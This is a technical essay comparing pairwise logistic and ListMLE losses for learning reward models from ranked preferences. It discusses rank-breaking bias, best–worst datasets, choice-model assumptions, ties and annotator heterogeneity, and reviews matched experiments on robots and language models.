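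Anyone who uses only the scores can ignore the standard errors, but some methods depend on them. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons are available. This happens because the data cover an action poorly, so its estimated reward may be too high by chance. This failure can occur with ListMLE as well as with the pairwise loss, because the two losses are the same for two-item rankings. Their solution is *pessimism*, judging each policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. If the standard errors were too small, pessimism would penalise poorly covered responses too little. Choosing new comparisons where the reward estimates are most uncertain also depends on measuring that uncertainty.

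### Which pairs to keep

Developers who break rankings into pairs don't always keep every pair. When building preference datasets, they often rank several responses and keep only the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. They could also keep only pairs of neighbours in the ranking, since the other comparisons follow from them. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, we can calculate the results from the table of probabilities at the start of the section.

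| Pairs kept | Odds that A beats C in the pairs kept |
| --- | --- |
| All pairs | 4 to 1 |
| First against each of the others | 4 to 1 |
| Second against third | 4 to 1 |
| Neighbours only | 2.75 to 1 |
| First against second | 2 to 1 |
| First against third (best against worst) | 8 to 1 |

The true odds of A over C are 4 to 1. More data don't correct the last three methods, because their estimates converge to the wrong values. Fitting the pairwise logistic loss to all the neighbouring pairs gives odds of about 2.9 to 1. This differs slightly from the raw count because the loss must also fit the other pairs. Fitting it to the best–worst pairs gives exactly 8 to 1.

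The bias arises because whether a pair stays in the data depends on who won. A and C form a best–worst pair only if B comes second, which happens with probability 2/3 when A comes first but only 1/3 when C does. A's wins over C are therefore twice as likely to stay in the data as its losses, which doubles A's apparent odds of beating C from 4 to 8.

Comparing the winner with every other response avoids this problem. Under Luce's choice axiom, A is four times as likely as C to be picked as best, whatever else is available, and the data includes a comparison of the two whenever either one wins. Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, use this to learn which products to offer customers. They count each purchase as a win over every other product on display, and their method works even though the selection keeps changing.

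*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, by Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, turns this reasoning into a test. A way of breaking rankings into pairs is consistent if, for every two items, the odds that one is ranked above the other among the pairs it keeps equal the ratio of their strengths. Keeping all pairs passes the test, and so does keeping every pair that includes at least one of the top $k$ items. Keeping just the neighbouring pairs passes only if all the items are equally strong, in which case there is nothing to learn. The paper's estimator solves linear equations instead of minimising the logistic loss, but pairs that pass the test also give the right scores with that loss.

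They tested several ways of breaking rankings into pairs on up to 1,000 rankings generated from the Plackett–Luce model. Using all pairs was at least as accurate as maximum likelihood, and using only pairs of neighbouring items was the least accurate. The result for all pairs is consistent with the theory, which guarantees maximum likelihood's advantage only for large samples. With 100 rankings of ten items, accuracy improved as they kept pairs from more of the top positions. Dropping the pairs among lower-ranked items therefore reduced precision without causing bias.

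On 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, maximum likelihood did best, using all pairs came second, and using only neighbouring pairs came last. But Azari Soufiani and colleagues had no true strengths to compare the estimates with, so they used the maximum-likelihood fit to the whole dataset as the right answer, which favoured that method. They also note that the Plackett–Luce model fits these rankings poorly.

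*Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) proved that under Plackett–Luce a selection of pairs is consistent only if it consists of complete choices. If it pairs the item in position $k$ with one lower item, it must pair it with every lower item. The table therefore gives the right odds for second against third, which is the whole of the last choice, and the wrong odds for first against second. One of the paper's examples seems to have these two cases reversed, but the theorem agrees with the count.

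### Best–worst datasets

The bias grows with the length of the ranking. Suppose one of $K$ responses is twice as strong as each of the others. Its true odds of beating any one of them are 2 to 1. Best–worst pairs give odds of $K$ to 1, and neighbouring pairs give $(K+2)/K$ to 1.

| K | All pairs | Best against worst | Neighbours only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.67 to 1 |
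| 4 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.50 to 1 |
| 9 | 2 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.22 to 1 |

With nine responses, keeping only the best and worst widens a score gap of 0.69 to 2.20. The order is still right, but in reinforcement learning the wider gaps weaken the drift penalty. Adjusting the penalty can't fully correct this because the gaps don't all grow by the same factor. For example, if responses A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the gap between A and B should equal the gap between B and C, but best–worst pairs give odds of 3.3 to 1 for A over B and 2.4 to 1 for B over C.

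Best–worst pairs also make a reward model look more accurate. With these strengths, a model that had learned the true scores would agree with 80% of best–worst pairs but only 71% of all pairs. Higher accuracy on a test set of best–worst pairs is therefore not evidence of a better reward model.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved in 2014 that estimates from best–worst pairs alone are inconsistent for a wide class of models in which people rank items by noisy impressions. The result holds for any shape of noise, as long as every impression is possible.

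If developers know only which response was best and which was worst, they can compare the best one with each of the others, which gives K − 1 pairs and no bias under Plackett–Luce. Using the worst one is harder, because comparing every other response with it would also introduce bias, giving odds of 5.8 to 1 for A over C in the example. The exact likelihood adds up the probabilities of all possible orders of the middle responses, of which there are 2 when K is 4 and 5,040 when K is 9.

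If developers still have the complete rankings, the safest choice is to keep all the pairs. Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed that when the noise is symmetric, as in a normal distribution, only the full set of pairs gives consistent estimates. Comparing just the winner with each of the others works under Plackett–Luce but gives biased scores under symmetric noise. The formula for each pair's probability also has to match the noise, so the logistic formula would be only an approximation if the noise is normal.

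## What does each loss assume about the people giving feedback?

The pairwise logistic loss assumes that everyone judges by the same scores, and that the odds between two responses depend only on the gap between their scores. ListMLE also assumes that the rest of the list doesn't change those odds, and that people rank from the top down with equal care at every stage. A triplet loss applied to preferences assumes that people choose whichever response is closer to an ideal point. People violate all these assumptions to some extent. Some violations only change the size of the gaps between scores, while others cause the model to rank the wrong response first.

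### Near-duplicate responses

The assumption that the rest of the list doesn't affect the odds is Luce's choice axiom, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to *RLHF and IIA* (2023), human preferences over text break it, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent. In the paper's example, the messages are "dog", "cat" and "feline", and the last two are virtually equivalent.

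Suppose half of all people prefer "dog", the other half prefer "cat", and nobody minds which word for a cat they get. Adding "feline" to the list should leave "dog" with 50% of first choices and split the rest between the two cat words. Plackett–Luce can't reproduce this, because giving all three words equal scores fits the vote between "dog" and "cat" but would give "dog" only a third of first choices. No scores fit both cases, so the fitted odds depend on the data and the loss.

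| Data and loss | Odds of "dog" over "cat" |
| --- | --- |
| All pairs from full rankings, pairwise logistic loss | 1 to 1 |
| Full rankings, ListMLE | 0.78 to 1 |
| Best of three, either loss | 2 to 1 |

In the full rankings, "dog" comes first half the time and last the other half. Although "dog" is chosen first more often than "cat", ListMLE gives it a lower score because it is never chosen second when it is still available.

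The pairwise loss gets the odds right here, but only because the two cat words are equally good. Suppose people split evenly between a funny answer and a serious one. A copy of the serious answer with a typo loses to the original 95% of the time, but it also splits the vote evenly with the funny answer, because people who want a serious answer still choose it despite the typo. No set of scores fits all three results. The even splits require the original and the copy to have the same score, and the 95% requires a gap of 2.9. With equal numbers of each comparison, the scores that minimize the pairwise logistic loss predict that the original beats the copy 79% of the time and the funny answer 66% of the time.

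The noisy-impression version of Plackett–Luce gives every response its own independent noise. This assumption fails for near-duplicates, because whatever draws someone to one wording of an answer also draws them to the other. Developers can avoid most of the problem by removing near-duplicates before anyone ranks the responses.

### A third response can change the winner

The fitted scores can also depend on which responses are in the list, even when no individual changes their mind. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. If the data contain only B and R, 60% of people prefer B, so B scores higher. If people rank all three, the pairwise loss puts R first, because R's average rank is 1.6 and B's is 1.8. ListMLE also puts R first, giving it a 53% chance of being the top choice, compared with 32% for B.

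*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in a simulation of RLHF. The trained policy almost never chose R when the preference data covered two options, but almost always chose it when the data covered three. The paper instead proposes using a maximal lottery, an option or random mixture of options that no other option beats by majority vote. The maximal lottery chose B close to 100% of the time in both cases. It is based on majority preferences and doesn't need a single score for each response.

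### Seeing K responses at once

A person's preference between two responses may also depend on which others are shown. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models choices in which adding a third option shifts the relative odds of the other two, and it uses the directions of these shifts to recover the person's underlying ranking. This effect can't arise when someone sees only two responses. It can arise when someone ranks three or more by repeatedly picking the best one left, because every choice but the last includes at least three options.

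People also overlook responses in long lists. *Attention Overload* (2021) attributes random-looking choices to what people notice rather than what they prefer, and assumes that each option gets less attention as the number of options grows. If a reader ranks three equally good responses but skips the third 20% of the time, putting it last whenever they skip it, it beats each of the others in only 40% of rankings, and both losses give it a score about 0.4 too low. Shuffling the display order spreads this penalty evenly over the responses, but the penalty still adds noise.

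Context effects remain when a ranking is split into pairs afterwards, because people made every comparison with the whole list in front of them. Removing these effects requires asking about each pair separately. Neither of these choice models was based on annotators reading long answers from a language model, so they don't provide an estimate of how large the effects are for that task.

### Careless choices further down the list

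Plackett–Luce uses the same scores for every choice in a ranking, so it assumes that a person takes as much care over seventh place as over first. A person would break this assumption by picking the best of three responses according to strengths of 4, 2 and 1, then losing interest and ordering the other two by tossing a coin.

| Loss | Odds of A over B | Odds of A over C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True odds | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
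| Top-1 ListMLE | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Pairwise logistic loss, all pairs | 1.8 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| ListMLE, full ranking | 1.8 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

The order is still right, but the gaps between scores are too small. ListMLE does slightly worse than the pairwise loss because it gives each pair in a late choice more weight than each pair in an early one. This weighting improves precision when people are careful throughout, but here it emphasises choices made at random.

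Top-k ListMLE solves the problem if developers know at which rank people stop choosing carefully, and position-aware ListMLE gives later choices less weight without dropping them. Neither is ideal if people easily identify the best and worst items but muddle the middle, because both also discount the choices near the bottom.

### Trying a different model of choice

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, treat the choice model as something developers can swap. Their method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, trains a language model directly, as DPO does, by maximising the likelihood of "best of the set" or "top k" judgements under the selected choice model. One of the two choice models they tested, the multinomial logit, is the softmax used in Plackett–Luce, so training with it on top-k choices amounts to top-k ListMLE on DPO's implicit scores.

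The other is a Mallows-type model, which depends only on the order of responses in a central ranking. Each better response in the set multiplies a response's relative chance of being picked by a number φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5 and the central ranking is A, B, C, the chances are 57%, 29% and 14%, the same as under Plackett–Luce with strengths of 4, 2 and 1. But if B drops out, the odds of A over C fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so this model doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. It does assume that the better of two responses wins equally often whether it is slightly or much better.

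To train with the Mallows model, Tang and Feng replace its all-or-nothing count of misordered pairs with a sigmoid. The gradient is then largest when two scores are close and shrinks as they move apart, even if they are in the wrong order. For a pair misordered by 5 points, the gradient's magnitude is 0.993 under the pairwise logistic loss and 0.007 under the Mallows loss, before the latter's prompt-level weighting. The Mallows loss is therefore less sensitive to wrong labels, but it also does little to correct serious mistakes.

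Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. The model being trained wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked them. The ordinary pairwise methods used only the best and worst responses. Tang and Feng then used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard to measure how often another language model, acting as judge, chose the trained model's answers over those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and an alternative score that corrects for length, since judges tend to favour long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems.

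These are the win rates for Llama, in per cent. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages the score over a response's length.

| Method and data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| SimPO, best against worst | 38.8 | 44.2 | 33.5 | 27.2 |
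| Mallows, best against worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | Not reported |
| Logit, best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Logit, top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows, best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows, top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

Tang and Feng conclude that ranked choices improve training, and the raw AlpacaEval scores support them. The best Mallows version scores 12.8 points higher than DPO. However, about two thirds of that gain appears when the Mallows loss trains on the same best–worst pairs as DPO, so most of it comes from the choice model rather than the extra data. The gain also almost disappears after the length correction, and with GPT-5-mini as judge, the top-two Mallows model is level with DPO and slightly behind SimPO.

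Results with the other base models were mixed. On AlpacaEval, the top-two Mallows version beat DPO 59.8% to 56.1% with Gemma and 37.6% to 19.9% with Mistral. After the length correction, it lost to DPO with Gemma (55.6% to 58.0%) but still won with Mistral (29.6% to 23.3%). On Arena-Hard, SimPO beat it 19.3% to 16.9% with Mistral.

The two rows with top-two data and a softmax-type model come closest to a comparison of losses alone. The logit loss beat DPO trained on all the implied pairs by 9.2 points on AlpacaEval, or 7.1 after the length correction, and took 3.5 hours to train, compared with 11.5 for DPO. However, the top two of five imply seven pairs per prompt. If training treated these pairs as separate examples, DPO may have overfitted, as InstructGPT's reward model did.

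Tang and Feng also varied how much of the ranking they used. With the Mallows model and five responses, the AlpacaEval win rate was 51.2% for the top one, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the full order. These differences are about the size of the standard error, 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that longer rankings may burden annotators and add noise, but their annotator was a reward model, so fatigue wasn't a factor. The experiment provides evidence about how to learn from an AI's rankings, but not about which choice model describes people best.

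Tang and Feng's framework also allows models with correlated noise, such as the nested logit. These would suit near-duplicate responses, since the noise can raise or lower the scores of similar responses together.

### Ties

If people use ties to say that the responses are equally good, averaging the ListMLE loss over every order the ties allow is better than breaking the ties at random. If a tie only means that they hadn't decided, the exact likelihood is the sum of those orders' probabilities. When A is ranked first and B and C are tied, this sum is just the probability of choosing A first, so it doesn't pull the scores of B and C together.

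Another repair is to give ties their own probability. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, adapt a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, in which a response wins only if it leads by more than a buffer α:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(s_B - s_A - \alpha).$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With α at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, two equally good responses tie 24% of the time. If one scores 2 points higher, they tie 11% of the time.

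Under the new likelihood, a tied pair pulls the two scores together and has no effect once they are equal. Plain DPO requires a winner, so it would push equal scores apart. But entering the tie as one win for each response is simpler, needs no new model, and has much the same effect as the new likelihood. If two scores are 1 point apart, the new likelihood pulls them together with a strength of 0.44, compared with 0.46 for the simpler method.

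Guo and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, meaning that GPT-4 gave both responses the same quality score. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, and report that their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO on held-out pairs and on a separate benchmark. It also did better than DPO on data without ties, where the two methods differ only in the buffer, which acts as a margin on clear wins. The benefit therefore doesn't all come from modelling ties.

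### When rank decides which responses get recorded

Under Plackett–Luce, partial rankings cause bias if responses are missing because of where they ranked, as in best–worst datasets, but not if they are missing by chance. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* gives an example in which people rank three items with strengths 14, 5 and 1, but the dataset keeps only the pair ranked first and second.

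| Comparison | True probability | Share of recorded pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 74% | 71% |
| A over C | 93% | 76% |
| B over C | 83% | 56% |

The weakest item looks much better than it is, because it enters the data only when it has done unusually well. In each pair, however, the better item still wins more often. The paper proves that under Plackett–Luce this holds for any rule that selects pairs by their positions alone. So with enough data, counting how many rivals each item beats by majority recovers the correct order. The paper's simulations suggest that fitting Bradley–Terry recovers it too, but the paper doesn't prove this.

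That depends on the rankings following Plackett–Luce. Suppose 80% of people rank one of three responses first and the other 20% rank it last. If the dataset keeps only the second and third places, the favourite appears only when it came last, so it loses every comparison. The same can happen even under Plackett–Luce if the rule for what to keep depends on the response itself, for example if it drops a response from every ranking except those in which it came last.

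Developers can avoid the bias by recording everything the person saw. If the person saw A, B and C and chose A and then B, the record is a full ranking of the three rather than one pair. ListMLE can use that ranking directly.

### Near-certain preferences

Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce also assume that score gaps add up, which lets a reward model infer a preference between two responses that people never compared directly. This inferred preference becomes sensitive to small errors when the observed preferences are close to 0% or 100%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) illustrates this with three options, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and two trained models. In the data, $i$ beats $k$ 99% of the time and $k$ beats $j$ 2% of the time. Both models get the second figure right and miss the first by about one percentage point, in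 opposite directions.

| Learned probability that $i$ beats $k$ | Score gap between $i$ and $k$ | Predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98.01% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.5% |

The paper gives the last figure as 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%. The two models look almost the same on the training data because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. A large change in the score gap there changes the probability only slightly. When people all agree, the pairwise logistic loss also keeps widening the gaps in these flat regions.

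Xu and Kankanhalli call a prediction sensitive if it changes faster than the probability it depends on, by more than a chosen factor. They prove that for rankings of three or more, the sensitive region is smaller under Plackett–Luce than under Bradley–Terry. For a factor of 2, the formulas give a sensitive region covering 7.4% of all combinations of the two probabilities under Bradley–Terry and less than 4.2% under Plackett–Luce. They suggest that longer rankings could therefore make models more robust.

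I don't think this result favours ListMLE, because it compares the probability of a pair under one model with the probability of a whole ranking under the other. Whole rankings have smaller probabilities, which leaves less room for change. For a single pair, a model trained with ListMLE uses the Bradley–Terry formula and is just as fragile. Collecting rankings can still help, because a person who ranks $i$, $j$ and $k$ together compares $i$ with $j$ directly.

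Xu and Kankanhalli also tested the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using DPO and made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples, the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0% to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained models' preferences sometimes swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Not all of the swings occurred where the theory predicts them, which Xu and Kankanhalli think may reflect the model's existing biases or difficulties in training. The experiment used only pairs, so it doesn't test their claim about rankings. One remedy is to weaken extreme preferences, for example with training targets below 1, though this understates how strongly people agree.

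### One shared taste

All these likelihoods treat disagreement as noise around a single set of scores. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices can't confirm this. A 50:50 split between A and B could mean that everyone wavers, that half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B, or that everyone considers the two equal and guesses. All three cases produce identical data, so no loss can distinguish them.

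Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate lasting disagreement between people from one person's wavering. If two people disagree 50% of the time but nobody contradicts themselves, all of the disagreement comes from differences between people. Letting people abstain shows which options they consider tied. Saravanan and colleagues tested both additions only on simulated data, and their formula assumes that remembering the first answer doesn't affect the second.

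Ignoring lasting disagreement between people can change which response wins. Suppose 60% of people score A 2 points above B, and 40% score B 4 points above A. B has the higher average score, but A wins 54% of comparisons, because the sigmoid turns a lead of 4 points into only slightly more wins than a lead of 2. According to *The Sign Estimator*, the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes that the best single policy uses the average reward across types of people. Finding that average requires some information about who the annotators are.

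Separating the groups is harder with pairs than with longer lists. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives a short proof for two equal-sized groups with exactly opposite tastes. Suppose one group gives A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other gives them −2, 0 and 2. The two groups' preferences cancel in every pair, so each comparison comes out 50:50, just as if nobody had any preference. But if people pick the best of three, A and C each get 44% and B gets 12%. We can then tell that the population is divided, because people with no preference would give each option a third.

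ListMLE won't find the groups by itself, because it still fits one score to each response. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use a mixture of Plackett–Luce models instead:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m P_m(\text{ranking}),$$

where $P_m$ is the Plackett–Luce probability under group $m$'s scores and $\alpha_m$ is that group's share of the data. Building on an earlier theorem, they show that rankings of K items almost always determine the mixture if the number of groups is at most

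$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six items are enough for two groups and rankings of eight are enough for six groups, while four or five items guarantee only one. This is a sufficient condition, so shorter rankings may also work. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem under which a single choice among three responses is enough. It requires that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that responses vary widely in those features, and that people's tastes are unrelated to the responses they see. Pairs can also be enough if developers know who gave each answer and each person compares many varied pairs. The more features there are, the more pairs each person must compare.

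Myers and colleagues tested their method on a simulated lunar lander and on videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. In simulations with two kinds of expert and 15 rankings of six trajectories, the two-group model's error fell as rankings came in, while the one-group model's typical error barely changed. They also developed a way to choose the most informative questions. In a lunar lander study with 24 people, each ranking question came with a randomly chosen instruction, either to land softly or to stay in the air, which wasn't given to the algorithm. With chosen questions, the model needed about 35% fewer rankings to reach the final accuracy it had with random questions. In the banana task, with 26 people, it needed about 10% fewer. The experiments compare two groups with one and chosen questions with random ones, but they don't compare rankings with pairs. The method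 also requires the number of groups to be specified.

Chidambaram and colleagues made that comparison with simulated annotators, who each answered one question by choosing the phrase that matched their personality from either two or three options. Two of the three personalities were exact opposites. The method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and training a separate language model for each group. These are the accuracies on each group's preferences.

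| Training | Group 1 | Group 2 (opposite of 1) | Group 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, best of two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known groups and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

A third option helped the two opposed groups by 6.9 and 3.4 points and slightly hurt the other group. Knowing the groups helped far more, though with more data. The test also held the number of questions fixed, but choosing among three phrases takes more reading and gives more information than choosing between two.

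## Which loss does better when both are trained on the same data?

Neither ListMLE nor the pairwise logistic loss reliably does better when models are trained on the same rankings. In the most closely matched experiments, the differences are within the noise. Training longer or choosing better data has changed the results far more than changing the loss.

Theory predicts a small difference between the pairwise loss and ListMLE. With rankings of five equally good responses, the pairwise loss needs only about 9% more rankings to match ListMLE's precision. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao could see ListMLE's advantage in their simulation because they knew the true weights and could measure the error directly. Most experiments instead train a robot or a language model on the preferences and count how often it succeeds, which adds noise.

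### Robots that learn from ranked images

The August 2026 study *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* comes closest to a fair test. It trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks from Meta-World, a standard collection of manipulation problems. After each attempt, the study drew images at random from everything the robot had done so far and had GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that handles images and text, rank them by progress towards the goal. A small neural network learned a reward from these rankings, and the robot then trained on that reward.

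The researchers trained one version of the reward network with ListMLE on the full rankings and another with the pairwise logistic loss on all the pairs in each ranking. Both versions received four rankings per round, of three, four or five images each, and used the same learning rate and other settings. The researchers ran every combination with five random seeds and tested each trained robot on 20 attempts. The table gives the average success rate and its standard error.

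| Task | K | ListMLE | Pairwise logistic, all pairs | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer Open | 3 | 74% ± 10.7 | 83% ± 3.4 | 0.436 |
| Drawer Open | 4 | 86% ± 3.7 | 84% ± 9.1 | 0.883 |
| Drawer Open | 5 | 81% ± 10.2 | 89% ± 7.1 | 0.607 |
| Door Close | 3 | 40% ± 16.4 | 44% ± 18.7 | 0.836 |
| Door Close | 4 | 48% ± 19.3 | 52% ± 16.0 | 0.839 |
| Door Close | 5 | 54% ± 13.2 | 47% ± 22.0 | 0.830 |
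| Button Press | 3 | 22% ± 5.6 | 36% ± 13.2 | 0.307 |
| Button Press | 4 | 41% ± 18.4 | 45% ± 8.2 | 0.845 |
| Button Press | 5 | 26% ± 6.2 | 7% ± 4.4 | 0.045 |

Only the last row has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. One such result in nine tests is not surprising, and the researchers corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of nine p-values by nine. The corrected p-value is 0.405.

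The researchers still present Button Press as cautious evidence that keeping the whole ranking can help when lists get longer, but their other results don't support this. Both losses did worse on that task with five images than with four, and ListMLE came out ahead only because the pairwise loss's result fell further, from 45% to 7%. On Drawer Open, the pairwise loss had the higher average with five images. Longer rankings may also have contained more guesswork, because the instructions required GPT-5.6 Luna to rank every image even when the images barely differed.

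The pairwise loss had the higher average in six of the nine rows. If we treat the 45 matched pairs of runs as independent, it leads by 1.7 percentage points overall, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 points in its favour to 9 points in favour of ListMLE. Individual rows are much less informative; for Door Close with five images, the interval runs from 78 points in favour of the pairwise loss to 92 points in favour of ListMLE.

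The data were not perfectly matched either. Each run ranked images of its own robot, so the reward networks learned from different images once the robots behaved differently. A reward network that did well early would get more images of successful behaviour later. Identical settings may also suit one loss better than the other, because the two losses produce gradients of different sizes.

A better loss had little room to stand out on Drawer Open, where several robots trained on learned rewards did at least as well as one trained on the simulator's own reward, which succeeded 86% of the time. There was plenty of room on Door Close and Button Press, where the simulator's reward led to success rates of 100% and 88% and neither loss came close.

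A second experiment gives an idea of how large a difference to expect. When the researchers collected one ranking per round instead of four on Drawer Open, with rankings of three, average success fell from 74% to 49% with ListMLE and from 83% to 55% with the pairwise loss. If every doubling of the data helps by the same amount, 9% more rankings would raise success by less than two percentage points. Detecting that would take thousands of matched runs because results varied so much from run to run.

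The choice of images mattered much more. With one ranking of three images per round, ListMLE's success rate over three seeds was 27% with random images and 93% with images from different stages of the task.

### Ranked lists built from ordinary comparisons

In an earlier experiment on Meta-World, described in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained robots on recorded behaviour, so the choice of loss could not affect which behaviour the robots learned from. A program used the true reward to determine whether one short clip was better than, worse than or equal to another. It added each clip to a ranked list by comparing it with the middle clip, then with the middle clip of the half where it belonged, and so on until it found the right place.

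Choi and colleagues then trained reward models on these lists with a list-wise loss and a pairwise loss. With 500 comparisons, the average success rate over eight tasks was 67.0% for the list-wise loss and 74.8% for the pairwise loss. With 1,000 comparisons, the averages were 70.1% and 82.9%. The pairwise loss did better on five of the eight tasks with 500 comparisons and on six with 1,000.

The gap between the two losses was often large on individual tasks, and which one did better depended on the task. With 500 comparisons, the list-wise loss reached 99.5% on a sweeping task and the pairwise loss 77.5%, but on pressing a button behind a wall, the list-wise loss reached only 17.7% and the pairwise loss 79.1%. The pairwise loss's results with 500 comparisons also varied more than the list-wise loss's on six of the eight tasks, although Choi and colleagues call the pairwise loss more stable.

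Choi and colleagues started from the Plackett–Luce model but trained with ListNet's top-one loss, using evenly spaced target scores based on rank. The loss they compared it with was not the usual RankNet loss either, so the study does not test ListMLE against RankNet.

Their pairwise loss is also unusual. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, but the network outputs an item's strength $p$ directly instead of its logarithm, the score $s$. The robot trains on $p$, which grows exponentially with $s$, so differences between good clips affect its training more than they would with the standard loss.

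The same paper has results for the standard pairwise logistic loss, and they depend heavily on how long training lasts. These are the average success rates over the eight tasks with 500 comparisons.

| Data and loss | 300 passes through the data | 5,000 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate pairs, pairwise logistic loss | 40.4% | 56.7% |
| Ranked lists, pairwise logistic loss | 45.9% | 74.6% |
| Ranked lists, pairwise loss on strengths | 74.8% | 81.0% |

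ListNet's 67.0% is far above the standard pairwise loss's result after 300 passes but below its result after 5,000. A comparison of only these two losses could therefore favor either one, depending on when training stopped. The comparison of list-wise and pairwise training doesn't mention tuning the two separately, so the pairwise loss's advantage may partly come from settings that suited it.

The first two rows help answer the other question, whether ranked lists are worth collecting. With the same loss and the same number of comparisons, lists did better after both lengths of training. Choi and colleagues found the same with human judgements on a button-pressing task. One of the researchers made 200 comparisons for each method, and the standard loss reached 78.3% with lists and 38.0% with separate pairs. The gap is large, but it comes from one person and one task. In this study, arranging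 the comparisons into lists gave the clearest benefit, and a pairwise loss was enough to get it.

### Reward models without a matched rival

The best-known language reward model trained with ListMLE provides little evidence about which loss does better. Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe the model in *Starling-RM-34B*. It has 34 billion parameters, and they trained it on GPT-4's rankings in a dataset called Nectar. According to The Decoder, Nectar has 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million pairwise comparisons. That is about 21 comparisons per prompt, the number of pairs in a ranking of seven responses.

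The larger model gave the better response the higher score in 80.7% of tests based on human preferences, 71.2% of truthfulness tests and 78.2% of safety tests. The smaller Starling-RM-7B-alpha did so in 76.2%, 68.4% and 76.7%. Because the models differ in size, these figures don't isolate the effect of the loss. To do that, we would need a model of the same size trained on pairs from the same rankings, and the model card doesn't include one.

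*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025), which trains a reward model for robot navigation, presents the same difficulty. The researchers asked people simple questions about what a robot could safely do, such as whether it could turn left, and used the answers to rank its possible movements. They then trained the reward model on these rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss. The paper reports a success rate at least 33.3% better than that of other vision-based navigation methods, but those methods differ from HALO in much more than the loss.

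*ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models by applying the Plackett–Luce loss to a ranking of comparisons instead of responses, with the strongest preferences first. Each comparison's score is the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and an extra item with a score of zero always comes last. With only one comparison in the list, the loss reduces to the pairwise logistic loss. With several, it also trains the model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. An ordinary pairwise loss doesn't use preference strength, so any gain over it could come from this extra information, the list-wise form, or both.

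### Training a language model directly

The largest matched comparison on language trains no reward model with the competing losses. It applies them to DPO's implicit scores. The score of response $y_i$ is

$$s_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\rho(y_i\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ is the model it started from. DPO normally uses the pairwise logistic loss, but ListMLE works on the same scores. In DPO's derivation, the true reward of each response is $s_i$ plus a term that would be very hard to compute. But that term depends only on the prompt, so, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, it cancels at every choice in the ranking.

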